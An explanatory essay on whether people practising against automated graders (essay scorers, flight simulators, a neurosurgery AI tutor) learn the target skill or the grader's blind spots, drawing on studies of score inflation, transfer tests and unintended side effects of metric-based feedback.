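# When humans are trained against AI graders: do they learn the skill or the grader?

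## What it means to learn the grader instead of the skill

An automated grader is any system that turns a person's performance into a score or feedback, whether it uses a few fixed rules or a large language model. These systems now grade essays, spoken English, student programs, simulated landings, simulated operations and job interviews, and many people practise against them for hours before a human judges their work. The target skill is the ability that the score is meant to measure, such as landing an aircraft or arguing a case in writing. Practice against a grader ought to raise the score by improving that skill, but it can also raise the score without improving the skill, and you can't tell from the score alone which happened.

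In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 on his first history homework on the online teaching platform Edgenuity. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark came back in under a second, which made his mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, realise that software had produced it. She worked out by trial and error what raised the mark, and her son began to answer with two full sentences followed by a string of every keyword that might apply. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes her as saying that he then got 100 per cent on every assignment "without learning a thing". This is a parent's judgment rather than a test result, but it is plausible. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that more than 20,000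 US schools used the platform and that short answers made up only a small part of the work.

### How graders produce a score

Edgenuity used the simplest kind of grader, in which experts write rules and software applies them. According to the company's website, as quoted by The Independent, an answer with none of the listed keywords earns zero and an answer with at least one earns 100. (That rule cannot yield a 50 on a single question, so the boy's first mark was presumably an average over several.) Expert rules can be much better than this. *Differentiating Measures of Learning (MOL) from Measures of Performance (MOP)* (Beaubien, Stacy and colleagues, 2015) studied US Navy pilots who practised carrier landings in a simulator. The study scored each landing by how far the aircraft strayed, on average, from the ideal angle of attack, glide slope and centre line, sampled forty times a second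 from the start of the final approach until touchdown. But the score still leaves out any aspect of a landing that doesn't affect those three measurements.

Other graders are statistical models of human judgment. Developers collect work that people have already scored, choose features a computer can measure, and fit the weights that best reproduce the human scores. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the approach to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted essay scores from word count, sentence length and punctuation. Its best-known descendant is e-rater, the scoring engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe its second version as based on a small set of meaningful features.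 Newer systems use a language model to measure the features. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) used one to look for signs of qualities such as collaboration in short written answers, then used regression to turn those signs into a score. They built and tested the system on 26,571 answers that trained people had rated.

A teacher who pastes a marking scheme into a chatbot has something in between, a model that applies written rules but hasn't been fitted to that teacher's own marks. Across 65 studies of language models as essay markers, Li and colleagues found that agreement with human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a good figure from one university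 is weak evidence about the next.

Programming courses mostly grade with an autograder, software that runs the student's program on a set of test inputs and compares the output with the right answer, without using human scores. If the tests are five lists to sort, a program that sorts will pass, but so will one that only stores the five sorted lists.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

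Developers usually defend a fitted grader by showing that it agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The trouble is that an agreement figure describes the grader together with a particular batch of work. Take the crudest case, a grader that predicts the human score H from essay length L alone. The fitted slope is

b = cov(H, L) / var(L)

and it records how much better the longer essays were among writers who had no special reason to write at length. In such a batch, people with more to say write more, so b is positive and the predictions are respectable. Now a student learns that length counts and pads an essay by 200 words. The machine score goes up by 200b. The human rating stays where it was, or drops. The original agreement figure is still correct, but it describes essays that this student no longer writes. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*,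 makes the same point about essay engines in general: they work from numerical proxies for good writing, and a student can insert the proxies into any paper, however incoherent.

ETS tested this on its own engine, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and programmers to submit essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the US National Council of Teachers of English, human readers came within a point of each other 92 per cent of the time, while e-rater came within a point of the readers only 65 per cent of the time and erred more often on the high side. Zhang (2013) reports in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* that one entry, which repeated several paragraphs 37 times, got e-rater's top score and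 the readers' lowest, and that ETS has since fixed that fault. Because these were experts trying to break the engine, the 65 per cent figure shows how far machine and human scores can differ but is very little guide to how often they do so in an exam hall.

Recent graders hold up better against the old tricks. When Walsh and Ivan pasted a second copy of each answer below the first, the mean score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. When earlier researchers tried this on a scorer of the previous generation, scores rose by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the question made no difference, and adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean only to 3.28. But Walsh and Ivan picked their tricks in advance and tried each one once. Their experiment did not include a learner who gets a score after each of a hundred attempts and can search for tricks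 that work.

### What a rising score can mean

A blind spot is a difference in performance that matters for the target skill but doesn't change the score, or changes it in the wrong direction. Every grader described so far has blind spots. Their effect on a learner depends on how the learner encounters them.

In the best case, the learner gets better at the skill and the score rises as a result. In gaming, the learner deliberately raises the score by means other than the target skill. The Simmons keyword string is gaming, and so is reciting a memorised template in an English exam. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect such recited answers.

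Unintended narrowing happens when a learner follows feedback in good faith, but the feedback covers only part of the skill, so the rest goes unpractised. For example, a pupil might spend a term on commas because her essay software flags every one and gives no feedback on evidence. Her score would rise, but it would then overstate how well she writes.

It would be a mistake to lump these two together, because the remedies differ. A detector can look for templates, and a candid gamer can describe the trick. Narrowing leaves nothing suspicious in the work, and the learner doesn't know about it either. (The line does blur. A student who notices that longer essays do better, and puts the effort where it buys the most marks, may be developing ideas or may be padding, and might not be able to say which.)

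In both cases the result is called score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the target skill, whether or not anyone intended it. The term comes from American school testing, where the evidence is far older than today's AI graders. After the spring of 1986, a large, poor urban district replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. In 1990 Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school score was 3.83, down from 4.25 in 1986, in units where one point is a school year. That is a drop of about four months, over a period when the district's official results showed a recovery.

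Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had scored lower on the old test because it no longer counted. They gave other pupils a parallel form of the new test, also with nothing at stake, and those scores were within a month of the official ones, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the drop. The share of minority pupils in the typical school hadn't changed much either. The reading results are less clear, because scores on the old test fell there too but the official scores never recovered, so there was no recovery to call illusory. The conclusion that teachers were teaching to the particular test is inferred from the scores.

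Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. As he explained again in Education Week (2008), scores on a well-targeted test will still inflate if people neglect other material that the scores are supposed to represent. This is narrowing on the scale of a school system, and something like it may still be happening. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared US state tests with a low-stakes national test from 2009 to 2024 and found that the state trends ran higher by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The paper lists teaching to the test as one possible cause, but it also lists differences in what the tests cover, so not all of the gap can be attributed to inflation.

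### Four checks on a gain

A transfer test puts the trained person in the real task without the grader, such as a pilot landing on a ship or a student writing for a reader. It comes closest to showing whether the person learned the skill, because knowing the grader doesn't help there. It needs a comparison group, since people also improve for other reasons, and a bad result doesn't show whether the learner gamed the grader, practiced too narrowly or simply forgot. Transfer tests are also expensive. Beaubien and colleagues say cost and logistics make them rare, and they could not arrange real landings for their own fifteen pilots.

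They used a video test instead, in which pilots watched eight seconds of an approach and judged how strong a correction it needed. A substitute like this, in another simulator or scenario, is a quasi-transfer test, and it won't reveal whether pilots have learned a quirk that it shares with the training simulator. As another safeguard, Beaubien and colleagues included seven experienced pilots. These pilots already knew how to land, so any improvement over the two days would have meant they were learning the simulator. They did not improve. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the novices' gains were real, which seems about right.

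Held-out measures, which are aspects of the performance that nobody taught or showed to the learner, are much easier to obtain, and a simulator often records plenty of them. If the taught measures improve while the held-out ones stay flat or get worse, narrowing is the likely explanation. The old test served as the held-out measure for a whole district in 1990. But this method works only if someone thought to record the aspect that suffered. Some held-out measures also change automatically with the taught ones. When a trainee surgeon slows down, for example, dozens of readings change at once, and it may be unclear which changes are improvements.

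In a blind human rating, a qualified person scores the work without knowing the machine score or whether the work was done before or after the practice. Human raters can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they also disagree with each other and can fall for some of the tricks that raise machine scores.

The remaining check is to withdraw the feedback. Many training systems provide augmented feedback, meaning cues or error signals that the real task lacks, and learners can come to depend on it. So the trainer removes it, waits, and measures again. The wait matters because, as Beaubien and colleagues point out, some of the improvement seen during practice is temporary. They also note that some conditions that lower practice scores, such as infrequent feedback, make the skill last longer. But withdrawing feedback won't reveal gaming if the same grader scores the later test, because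 a memorized list of keywords will work just as well a month later.

### A worked example, and the trouble with raters

The following numbers are invented. Sixty-four students practise essay writing against a scoring engine for a term, and their mean machine score rises from 3.0 to 4.0. Blind raters then score the same essays, and their mean goes from 3.0 to 3.1. The confirmed share of the gain is

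(3.1 − 3.0) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 0.1

or a tenth. The other nine tenths are unconfirmed, which is weaker than false. The division also assumes that a point means the same on both scales, a fair assumption if the developers fitted the engine to human scores in the first place.

The estimate of a tenth is imprecise. If the change in a student's human rating has a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the mean change is 0.8/√64 = 0.1, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The raters might be confirming none of the gain or nearly a third of it. The 0.1 could also combine a gain in one skill with a loss in another. Suppose students' grammar improved, adding 0.4 to the ratings, but their argument, which nobody practised, got worse and took away 0.3. A single overall rating would show slight progress, while separate ratings for grammar and argument would show the decline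 in argument.

The human raters may also be wrong, and Zhang lists their known faults: some are consistently harsher than others, some avoid the ends of the scale, some let a good impression of one feature influence their judgement of the whole essay, and their standards drift over time. Mixing the early and late essays before scoring keeps most of the drift out of the comparison, and adding raters averages out much of the remaining error, but not a weakness that all the raters share. Zhang notes that long words and memorised text may sway humans as well as machines. NCTE, which opposes machine scoring, says that testing programmes train people to score like the machines, for example by telling them not to judge whether the facts in an essay are right. Raters trained this way will agree with the machine even about an essay full of factual errors.

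Samant and colleagues, most of them at the testing company Pearson, describe a shared weakness of this kind. A rater who meets a memorised template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognises the template only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. In one exercise, 4,000 exam answers were read in two rounds and labelled for whether they contained a template, and the labels matched in 77 per cent of cases. In each round, about 71 per cent of the answers were labelled as containing one, so 59 per cent of the labels would have matched by chance. Agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect (Pearson reports a kappa of 0.446). A blind rater who reads only a few essays will find it hard to spot a template, so even the 3.1 in the invented example could be too high.

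## Flight simulators: landings scored on the ground and in the air

Flying offers an unusually clear test of whether practice transfers to the real task. A student pilot who has practised landings in a simulator must eventually land an aeroplane, and an instructor sitting beside the student decides when they can do it alone.

### How a simulator grades a manoeuvre

In a level turn, the pilot banks the aircraft to a set angle and holds it there without climbing, descending or changing speed. Heath and Crier (2003), in *Comparison of Different Methods of Grading a Level Turn Task*, graded students' turns by computer in two ways, while two certified flight instructors graded the same turns from videotape. One computer method used tolerances, which are limits set in advance on how far bank angle, altitude and airspeed may stray from their targets. The computer checked the readings at several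 moments and based the grade on whether they were within those limits.

The other method measures the size of the error. It scales the altitude error and the bank error so that feet and degrees can be combined, calls the results a and b, and computes a performance index:

P = √(a² + b²)

Ali, Khan and colleagues, in *Development and Assessment of a Novel Training Package For Basic Maneuvering Tasks*, the final report of the NASA-funded project at Tuskegee University that produced this work, give the conversion to a grade:

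G = 1 / (0.25 + P)

A perfect turn has P = 0 and earns 4.0, the top of the American college grading scale. A turn with P = 0.25 earns 2.0, and one with P = 0.75 earns 1.0.

This formula omits airspeed, so a student who holds altitude and bank while the aircraft slows throughout the turn still gets 4.0. The tolerance method would detect the slowing once the speed left its permitted band, but it scores a turn flown exactly on target the same as one that wobbles just inside the limits.

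Commercial systems also apply grading rules. *Can Synthetic Coaching Using an Immersive Training Device Effectively Train Student Pilots?* (Scielzo, Eves and Hartzler, 2023) describes a system from the training company CAE that uses criteria adapted from the US Air Force. Because the overall grade is not an average, a cadet who fails the takeoff checklist can get "unsatisfactory" for the whole takeoff, however well the aircraft climbs. This is probably a sensible safety rule, but it means a cadet's score can jump because they remembered one checklist item, even if their handling of the aircraft hasn't changed.

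Writing such rules for every aircraft and manoeuvre takes a lot of expert time, so Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues at Lockheed Martin tried using language models instead. In *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models* (2025), they gave open models from 2024 a set of flight manuals and the recorded data from a takeoff and a landing in a simulated Cessna. The models had to work out the correct limits and check the pilot against them. The best version earned 71 per cent on the team's own rubric. A student who trusted its feedback would be practising to the wrong standard, because it confused climbing with descending, misjudged whether values were in range, and sometimes invented limits. In one case it gave a top speed of 65 knots where the documents indicated 120.

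Today's models are much stronger and should make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model would not fix the sampling. To save space, the system kept one reading every two seconds. The hardest part of the landing is the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. It can take less than two seconds, so it could fall between two readings. *Design and Evaluation of a Haptic Aid for Training* (Deldycke, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2018) put the minimum at 1.73 seconds on average for a small jet.

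### Do the grades match the instructors'?

At Tuskegee, thirty-three novices flew a straight-in landing approach on a desktop simulator, and three instructors graded the flights. The flights also received computed scores based on the standard deviations of the errors in runway alignment, rate of descent and airspeed. If these were literally standard deviations, they ignored constant errors, so a pilot who flew the whole approach ten metres left of the centre line would score perfectly on alignment. Ali and colleagues report correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between the computed scores and the instructors' grades.

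The instructors agreed with each other better than that, but not especially well. The squared correlations between pairs of them were 0.43 to 0.51 (correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71). The team then selected the seven flights on which all three instructors had named the same best-controlled and worst-controlled parameters. On those flights, the squared correlations between computed and human grades rose to between 0.63 and 0.82. The team then used a composite of the three errors to grade every flight.

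That seems to overrate the computer. The composite score may be sound, and the instructors may have been inconsistent on the other 26 flights. Or the score may work only when a flight is so plainly good in one respect and bad in another that anyone could grade it. Seven flights are too few to tell, especially since the researchers chose them because the humans agreed.

Instructors' grades are an unreliable standard, however. *Utilising Video Recordings to Assess Student Pilot Performance* (Moncion, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared grades given live during a simulated training flight with grades given from video. There were major changes in 19.6 per cent of the grades, some of which moved a student into or out of the failing category. The video may have hidden something that was visible live, or the graders may have been inconsistent. Either way, a computed score could still be useful even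 if it correlates poorly with one instructor's grades on one day. A better test would be whether students who practised in the simulator then needed less training in the air.

### The landing experiment that came out differently in the air

A team of American researchers did this with beginners learning to land. *Simulator Scene Detail and Visual Augmentation Guidance in Landing Training* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1991) gave the early results, and *Transfer and quasi-transfer effects of scene detail and visual augmentation* (Lintern, Taylor and colleagues, 1997) gave a fuller account. The team and design match so closely that the papers almost certainly report one experiment, and they should count as one piece of evidence.

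The students practised landings in a simulator that showed a view of the runway. The researchers varied how much detail the scene contained, how many practice landings each student made, and whether the display included augmented guidance, which added visual cues to the correct path. A control group spent the same time in the simulator with no outside view, flying a set pattern on instruments. The researchers then tested the students both in a standard configuration of the simulator and in an aircraft, where they recorded how much landing training each student needed before being allowed to fly solo.

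In the simulator test, Taylor and colleagues found advantages for more practice, for augmented guidance and for the moderately detailed scene. But in the aircraft, students who had trained with the low-detail scene needed fewer landing sessions than those who had trained with moderate detail, so a flying school that relied only on the simulator test would have chosen the less effective scene.

Students in the control group, who had never seen a simulated runway, did better in the aircraft than the moderate-detail group, both on assisted landings and on the number of landing sessions. So for some beginners, practising landings with a view was worse than not practising them. Lintern and colleagues still conclude that both visual and non-visual simulator practice built skills that carried over to the aircraft, which makes sense if much of what a beginner needs is a feel for the controls.

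Augmented guidance improved transfer to flight for students who trained with the low-detail scene and reduced it for those who trained with the moderate-detail scene. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that students come to depend on extra cues, because such dependence should reduce transfer in both groups.

The scenery result may have occurred because a more detailed scene gives beginners things to steer by that exist only in the simulator. In a bare scene they have little to look at except the outline of the runway, which every real airfield also has. This is a guess, and it doesn't obviously explain the effect of the guidance. But it would explain why the simulator test missed the problem, since students who had learned to steer by simulated scenery could keep doing so during the test.

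The simulator test was a quasi-transfer test, and this result is a good reason to treat such tests with caution, because it shows that a reasonable-looking test on the ground can rank two ways of training in the opposite order from performance in the aircraft. But this was one experiment with beginners and decades-old graphics, so it doesn't show that low detail is better in general.

### When practice feedback becomes a crutch

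The best-known account of how feedback can spoil learning is the guidance hypothesis, which Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter set out in a 1984 review of experiments on learning movements. It holds that feedback improves performance during practice by steering the learner towards the right movement, but that a learner who can rely on it has less reason to work out what a correct movement looks and feels like, and so performs worse when the feedback goes away. If this is right, the kind of practice that produces the best scores can also produce the worst results on a later test without feedback.

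A pilot trained with visual cues may learn to follow the cues instead of reading the runway. Two possible remedies are to show the cues only when the trainee goes wrong and to phase them out. Lintern tested supplementary visual cues for landing in a simulator experiment published in 1980. Deldycke and colleagues count it among several experiments in which cues worked better when they appeared only after the trainee strayed outside a set boundary.

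They also describe a driving-simulator study by de Groot and colleagues with a similar result. Drivers who got feedback through the controls kept to their lane better than a control group during practice, but the advantage then faded. On a delayed test, the drivers who had felt the feedback only when off target did better than both the control group and those who had felt it when on target.

The Tuskegee team got more mixed results with hoops drawn in the simulated sky, which trainees fly through when they are on the correct path. All the trainees then flew a harder task with no hoops. On the level turn, those who had trained with hoops did better than those who hadn't, and a few hoops worked better than many. On the landing approach, novices who had trained with hoops did worse than those who hadn't, except that those whose hoops had gradually disappeared did slightly better. Ali and colleagues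 also include a later thesis that found no statistically significant difference on the landing task, perhaps because the runway and its approach lights already supplied the information. The landing result is suggestive at best, but the effects of fading the hoops and of using fewer were both in the direction the guidance hypothesis predicts.

### The Delft flare experiment

Deldycke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built feedback into the control stick and designed it with this danger in mind. Trainees would feel nothing unusual during a good flare. If they pulled back too early, the stick stiffened. If they were about to hit the runway without having pulled back, it pulsed in the nose-up direction. If they pulled so hard that the aircraft was about to stop descending or climb again, a mistake pilots call ballooning, it pulsed nose-down. The researchers expected trainees to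 fly better flares by learning to avoid the pulses, without coming to depend on them.

Sixteen students with no flying experience took part, eight with the special stick and eight without. Each made 40 training landings over two days in a full-motion simulator, then eight landings with the stick feedback switched off, then ten more on an unfamiliar, steeper approach to a narrower runway. After every training landing, the experimenter told the trainee whether the touchdown point and the vertical speed at touchdown were within the desired limits. This was in effect a very simple grader with two rules, neither of which covered the path the aircraft had followed on the way down.

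Successful landings, as defined by those two rules, rose in the stick-feedback group from an average of 38 per cent in training to 65 per cent in the evaluation. Ballooning didn't improve in that group, occurring on 20 per cent of training landings and 25 per cent of evaluation landings. In the other group it fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Trainees said afterwards that their main aim had been a good touchdown, because that was what they got feedback on after each landing. The researchers suspect that the trainees learned to use the pulses as markers on the way to a good touchdown, instead of treating them as warnings and trying to avoid them.

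The graded outcome improved while an ungraded part of the skill didn't, which looks like unintended narrowing. But the touchdown grader can't be the whole explanation, because the group without stick feedback heard the same touchdown results and its ballooning fell during training. If the difference between the groups is real, the pulses must have contributed to it. With eight people in each group, however, the gap in ballooning was not statistically significant. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment, although the researchers chose the new trainees so that the groups started with similar skill.

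Trainees mostly did not show the expected dependence on the stick feedback. Their performance showed no clear drop when the feedback was removed or when they flew the unfamiliar approach. One kind of feedback may have helped. Trainees whose stick stiffened began their flares on a standard approach at an average height of 5.8 metres during training, close to the 5.7 metres at which the stiffness disappeared, and they stayed near that height (6.1 metres) without it. But trainees without the special stick, who flared too high at first, had also reached an average of 5.7 metres by the evaluation, so the aid may only have helped people reach sooner a height they would have reached anyway.

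Hoops, scenery and pulses in a control stick provide only indirect evidence about graders. The analogy holds to the extent that a score displayed after each attempt is also feedback that the real task doesn't supply. But a trainee may depend on a hoop from one second to the next, whereas a score arrives afterwards and affects what the trainee tries to do next time. The touchdown results at Delft worked like a score in this respect, which makes them closer to a grader than anything in the older landing research.

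### Synthetic instructors

In the CAE study, Scielzo and colleagues trained 30 Japan Air Self-Defense Force cadets for an hour in a virtual-reality simulator. Each cadet flew six takeoffs or six landings, alternating between day and night. A synthetic instructor gave spoken directions and prompts, and the software graded each attempt. The mean grade rose from 2.90 on the first daytime attempt to 3.63 on the last, and from 3.00 to 3.78 at night. Scielzo and colleagues, who all work for CAE, call this a full letter grade, though it is about three quarters of one.

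Some of the cadets' improvement must have come from learning to operate the simulator. They had up to eight minutes to get used to it before the graded attempts began, and the landing gear and flaps had only virtual controls. Weaker cadets on the takeoff task improved from 1.00 to 4.00 on a single item, the climb check, which suggests that remembering procedures also accounted for a good part of the improvement. Procedures are part of flying, but the cadets did not improve significantly on daytime landings, where handling matters most.

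The study also provides little evidence about the synthetic instructor, because a human instructor reviewed the score with each cadet after every attempt and advised on how to improve. It had no control group and no test in an aircraft. The authors claim that synthetic coaching protects against negative training (acquiring bad habits that are hard to break) much as a human instructor does. The experiment didn't test this, and a bad habit that the grader didn't measure wouldn't have lowered the score.

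NAWCTSD, the US Navy's centre for training systems, ran a better test with a virtual instructor called VIPER, which demonstrates manoeuvres, watches the student practise them in virtual reality and points out errors. Human instructors graded the same students in real aircraft. The Navy scores each flight by dividing the student's total grade by the minimum total required, so 1 means adequate. The 52 students who completed 18 hours of assigned practice with VIPER averaged 1.23. The 64 who completed the same practice in virtual reality without VIPER averaged 1.18, and 836 earlier students who had no virtual reality practice averaged 1.13.

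The gap between VIPER and unassisted practice is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which would be a substantial benefit if VIPER caused it. But the Navy didn't assign students at random. The first 158 recruits practised without VIPER and the next 134 with it. About 60 per cent of each group then dropped out or failed to finish. Many of the VIPER students left because the early software kept crashing, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined. When the researchers compared the groups flight by flight, only one flight in 33 showed a difference at the strict threshold they had chosen. However, instructors reported that some students had logged VIPER hours with VIPER switched off, which would tend to hide a real benefit.

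The evidence that VIPER helped is moderate, and there's no sign that practising with it made students worse in the air. But the instructors worried about the landing pattern, the circuit that leads up to a landing. A pilot can fly it correctly in several ways, and VIPER's grading was too rigid to recognise them all, so it could mark down correct flying. NAWCTSD warns that a system like this could teach students to abandon good practices, and suggests that the landing pattern may have to be removed from VIPER's list of manoeuvres.

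Guthridge (2025), in *Quantifying the Transfer Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Simulator Pre-Training Program*, also followed students into the aircraft. The study involved 37 student pilots and a simulator course, guided by AI, that came before their ordinary flight training. It used the Transfer Effectiveness Ratio, a standard measure in aviation:

TER = (C − E) / S

C is the number of flying hours students need without the simulator, E is the number they need after training in it, and S is the number of hours they spent in it. Suppose students need 20 flying hours before their first solo without the simulator, and 17 after a six-hour simulator course. The ratio is (20 − 17)/6 = 0.5, so each simulator hour saved half an hour of flying.

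Guthridge found that the course reduced flight hours, ground training hours and the number of days before the first solo. Guthridge's dissertation, *Evaluating Virtual Reality*, reports that an AI instructor prepared students for the aircraft about as well as a human one, apparently based on the same 37 people. That is encouraging, but a study with so few students could easily miss a moderate difference between the two kinds of instructor. The savings in hours and days also reflect the whole course, so we can't tell how much the automated feedback contributed.

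*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent AI coach that teaches people to race drones. The coach shares the controls with the learner and estimates the learner's skill from how quickly the drone passes through each gate. A learner could raise that estimate by flying recklessly. After coaching, however, learners had both faster laps and fewer failures, so they don't seem to have gained speed by giving up control.

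### A harmful lesson, and the question of gaming

Simulator training can teach a response that is dangerous in the air. On 12 November 2001 American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, ran into the wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard in alternation, the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. In its 2004 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed his unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder, and listed the design of the A300's rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme as contributing factors.

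One of the programme's simulator exercises presented a wake encounter as a violent roll, during which the simulator at first limited the effect of the pilot's controls. The board concluded that this could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does, and encouraged him to use the controls in a way that would have very different results in a real aircraft. No automated grader was involved, but one that measured only recovery within the simulator could not have detected the problem, because a pilot can respond well to a simulated emergency and still be learning the wrong thing.

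None of these studies documents a pilot deliberately gaming an automated grader. The Delft trainees aimed for the touchdown results they were given, but they were trying to land well, and the VIPER students who switched the system off did so to avoid crashing, not to raise a score. The lack of documented gaming may be partly because nobody was looking for it. Student pilots may also have little to gain from gaming, since in the Navy programme the grades that affected a student's career came from flights in a real aircraft with an instructor on board.

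## Brain surgery simulators: four metrics taught, 52 others changed

Unlike a student pilot, who can fly a real aircraft with an instructor on board, a first-year medical student can't operate on a real brain tumour to show whether simulator practice worked. But surgical simulators record many measures that a tutor doesn't teach. A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal used these to check its own AI tutor and found that students had changed on many of them.

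### How the tutor works

The students practise removing a tumour from just beneath the thin membrane that covers the brain, while sparing the healthy tissue and blood vessels around it. On the NeuroVR simulator, they hold two handles that push back as real instruments would. The dominant hand controls an aspirator that sucks the tumour away, and the other controls forceps that lift the membrane and seal bleeding vessels. The simulator records 54 variables fifty times a second, including the position of each instrument and the size of the tumour.

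The researchers computed 270 metrics from these recordings, a third each for the whole operation, the periods of tumour removal and the periods spent suctioning blood. They then looked for the few that best separate skilled people from novices. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting tutor, usually called the VOA. The study's 28 skilled participants included 14 staff neurosurgeons. The researchers used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary separating two groups of examples by the widest margin. They narrowed the metrics to four by adding and dropping some and consulting experts. Two concern safety (the average rate of bleeding and the greatest force the student applies with the forceps) and two concern movement (the average distance between the instrument tips and the acceleration of the forceps).

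Using those four metrics, the algorithm classified 92 per cent of participants correctly, according to *Intelligent Assessment Systems in Medical Education*, a review of such tools. The review reports 100 per cent sensitivity and 82 per cent specificity, so all the errors were of one kind, presumably novices classified as skilled.

After each operation, the VOA compares the student with the experts, starting with safety. If it classes the student as a novice on either safety metric, the student gets spoken and video instruction on that metric. The student has to reach expert level on both before the VOA moves on to movement.

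The problem with choosing what to teach this way is that the algorithm selects metrics for telling experts from novices, so it can drop a metric that duplicates another. If people with steady forceps also tend to move the aspirator quickly, aspirator speed adds nothing to the classification and gets dropped. But that link holds among people who learned surgery in the ordinary way, and a student coached only on the forceps could learn to steady them without moving the aspirator any faster. (Essay length similarly predicts quality until somebody teaches students to write longer essays.) Also, none of the four metrics measures how much tumour is removed, so a student could apparently do well on all four while barely operating.

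### The 2022 trial against human instructors

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction on Learning* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students with no surgical experience, 23 to the VOA, 24 to a human instructor and 23 to a control group that got no feedback. Each student had five minutes to remove each of five practice tumours, then 13 minutes to remove a sixth, more realistic one. The instructors were two senior neurosurgery residents. Because of the pandemic they watched remotely on a screen, and they followed a script when they gave feedback between operations, so the trial compared the VOA with remote, scripted teaching, not in-person teaching by a surgeon.

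The main outcome was a score from a second AI system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), a neural network that estimates the operator's skill five times a second, from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Over the five practice operations, the VOA students rose from −0.57 to 0.14, while the instructor group went from −0.60 to −0.62 and the controls from −0.53 to −0.56. On the realistic tumour, the VOA students were still ahead, by 0.53 over the instructor group and 0.49 over the controls.

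Those gaps probably overstate the VOA's benefit, because four of the 16 measurements that go into the ICEMS score are the four it teaches (though eight of the others improved too). Experts who didn't know which group a student belonged to also rated videos of the realistic operation. They used the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) to score qualities such as respect for tissue on a seven-point scale, rather than marking whether the student completed each step, as they would on a clinical checklist. The VOA students averaged 4.63 overall, the instructor group 4.40 and the controls 3.86, and none of these differences was statistically significant. OSATS is biased toward the instructor group, because the instructors taught from its six categories. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

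The human teaching did not improve students' ICEMS scores. Yet the blinded raters scored the instructed students higher than the controls, by 1.18 points on instrument handling, 1.07 on economy of movement and 0.85 on respect for tissue. If the raters were right, the ICEMS misses much of what a human teacher passes on. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that it may miss an organised plan for removing the tumour, which would be hard to detect in readings taken every fifth of a second.

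The VOA also taught its four metrics less consistently than the headline score suggests. All 23 of its students passed the safety step, but only 14 completed the movement step. Bleeding rate, one of the four, varied so much between students that the groups did not differ on it.

### The other changes

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the recordings, comparing the 23 VOA students with the 23 controls and leaving out the instructor group. They also used data from 14 neurosurgeons, with a median of 12.5 years in practice, who had performed the same simulated operation five times without feedback. The expert benchmark for each metric was their average, plus or minus one standard deviation. The researchers excluded the 90 metrics on suctioning blood, because the amount of bleeding varied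 too much, and compared each student's first and fifth operations on the remaining 180.

As a group, the VOA students reached the benchmarks on the four taught metrics. In total, 62 metrics changed significantly in the VOA group. Ten of those also changed in the control group, so 52 changed only in the VOA group.

Some of the side effects were welcome. By the fifth operation, the VOA students were destroying healthy tissue at a lower rate than the controls. The difference was about three quarters of the surgeons' average rate, and the students' rate had come within the surgeons' range. The force they applied with the forceps also fluctuated less than the controls' or the surgeons' did.

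Practising with the VOA made students gentler but slower. Their dominant hand moved more slowly than the controls', by nearly half the surgeons' average speed, and they removed tumour more slowly, by about a third of the surgeons' average rate. On both measures they ended up further from expert level than they had started. The controls, who practised without advice, got faster at removing tumour and did more damage to healthy tissue.

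The students did what the feedback told them to do and had nothing to win, so they weren't gaming the metrics. The feedback on acceleration was about the forceps hand, but the aspirator hand slowed down as well. The researchers suggest a neurological explanation, that concentrating on the weaker hand alters how the brain controls the stronger one. A simpler explanation may be that if you have to keep two instrument tips close together and move one of them gently, you have little choice but to slow the other.

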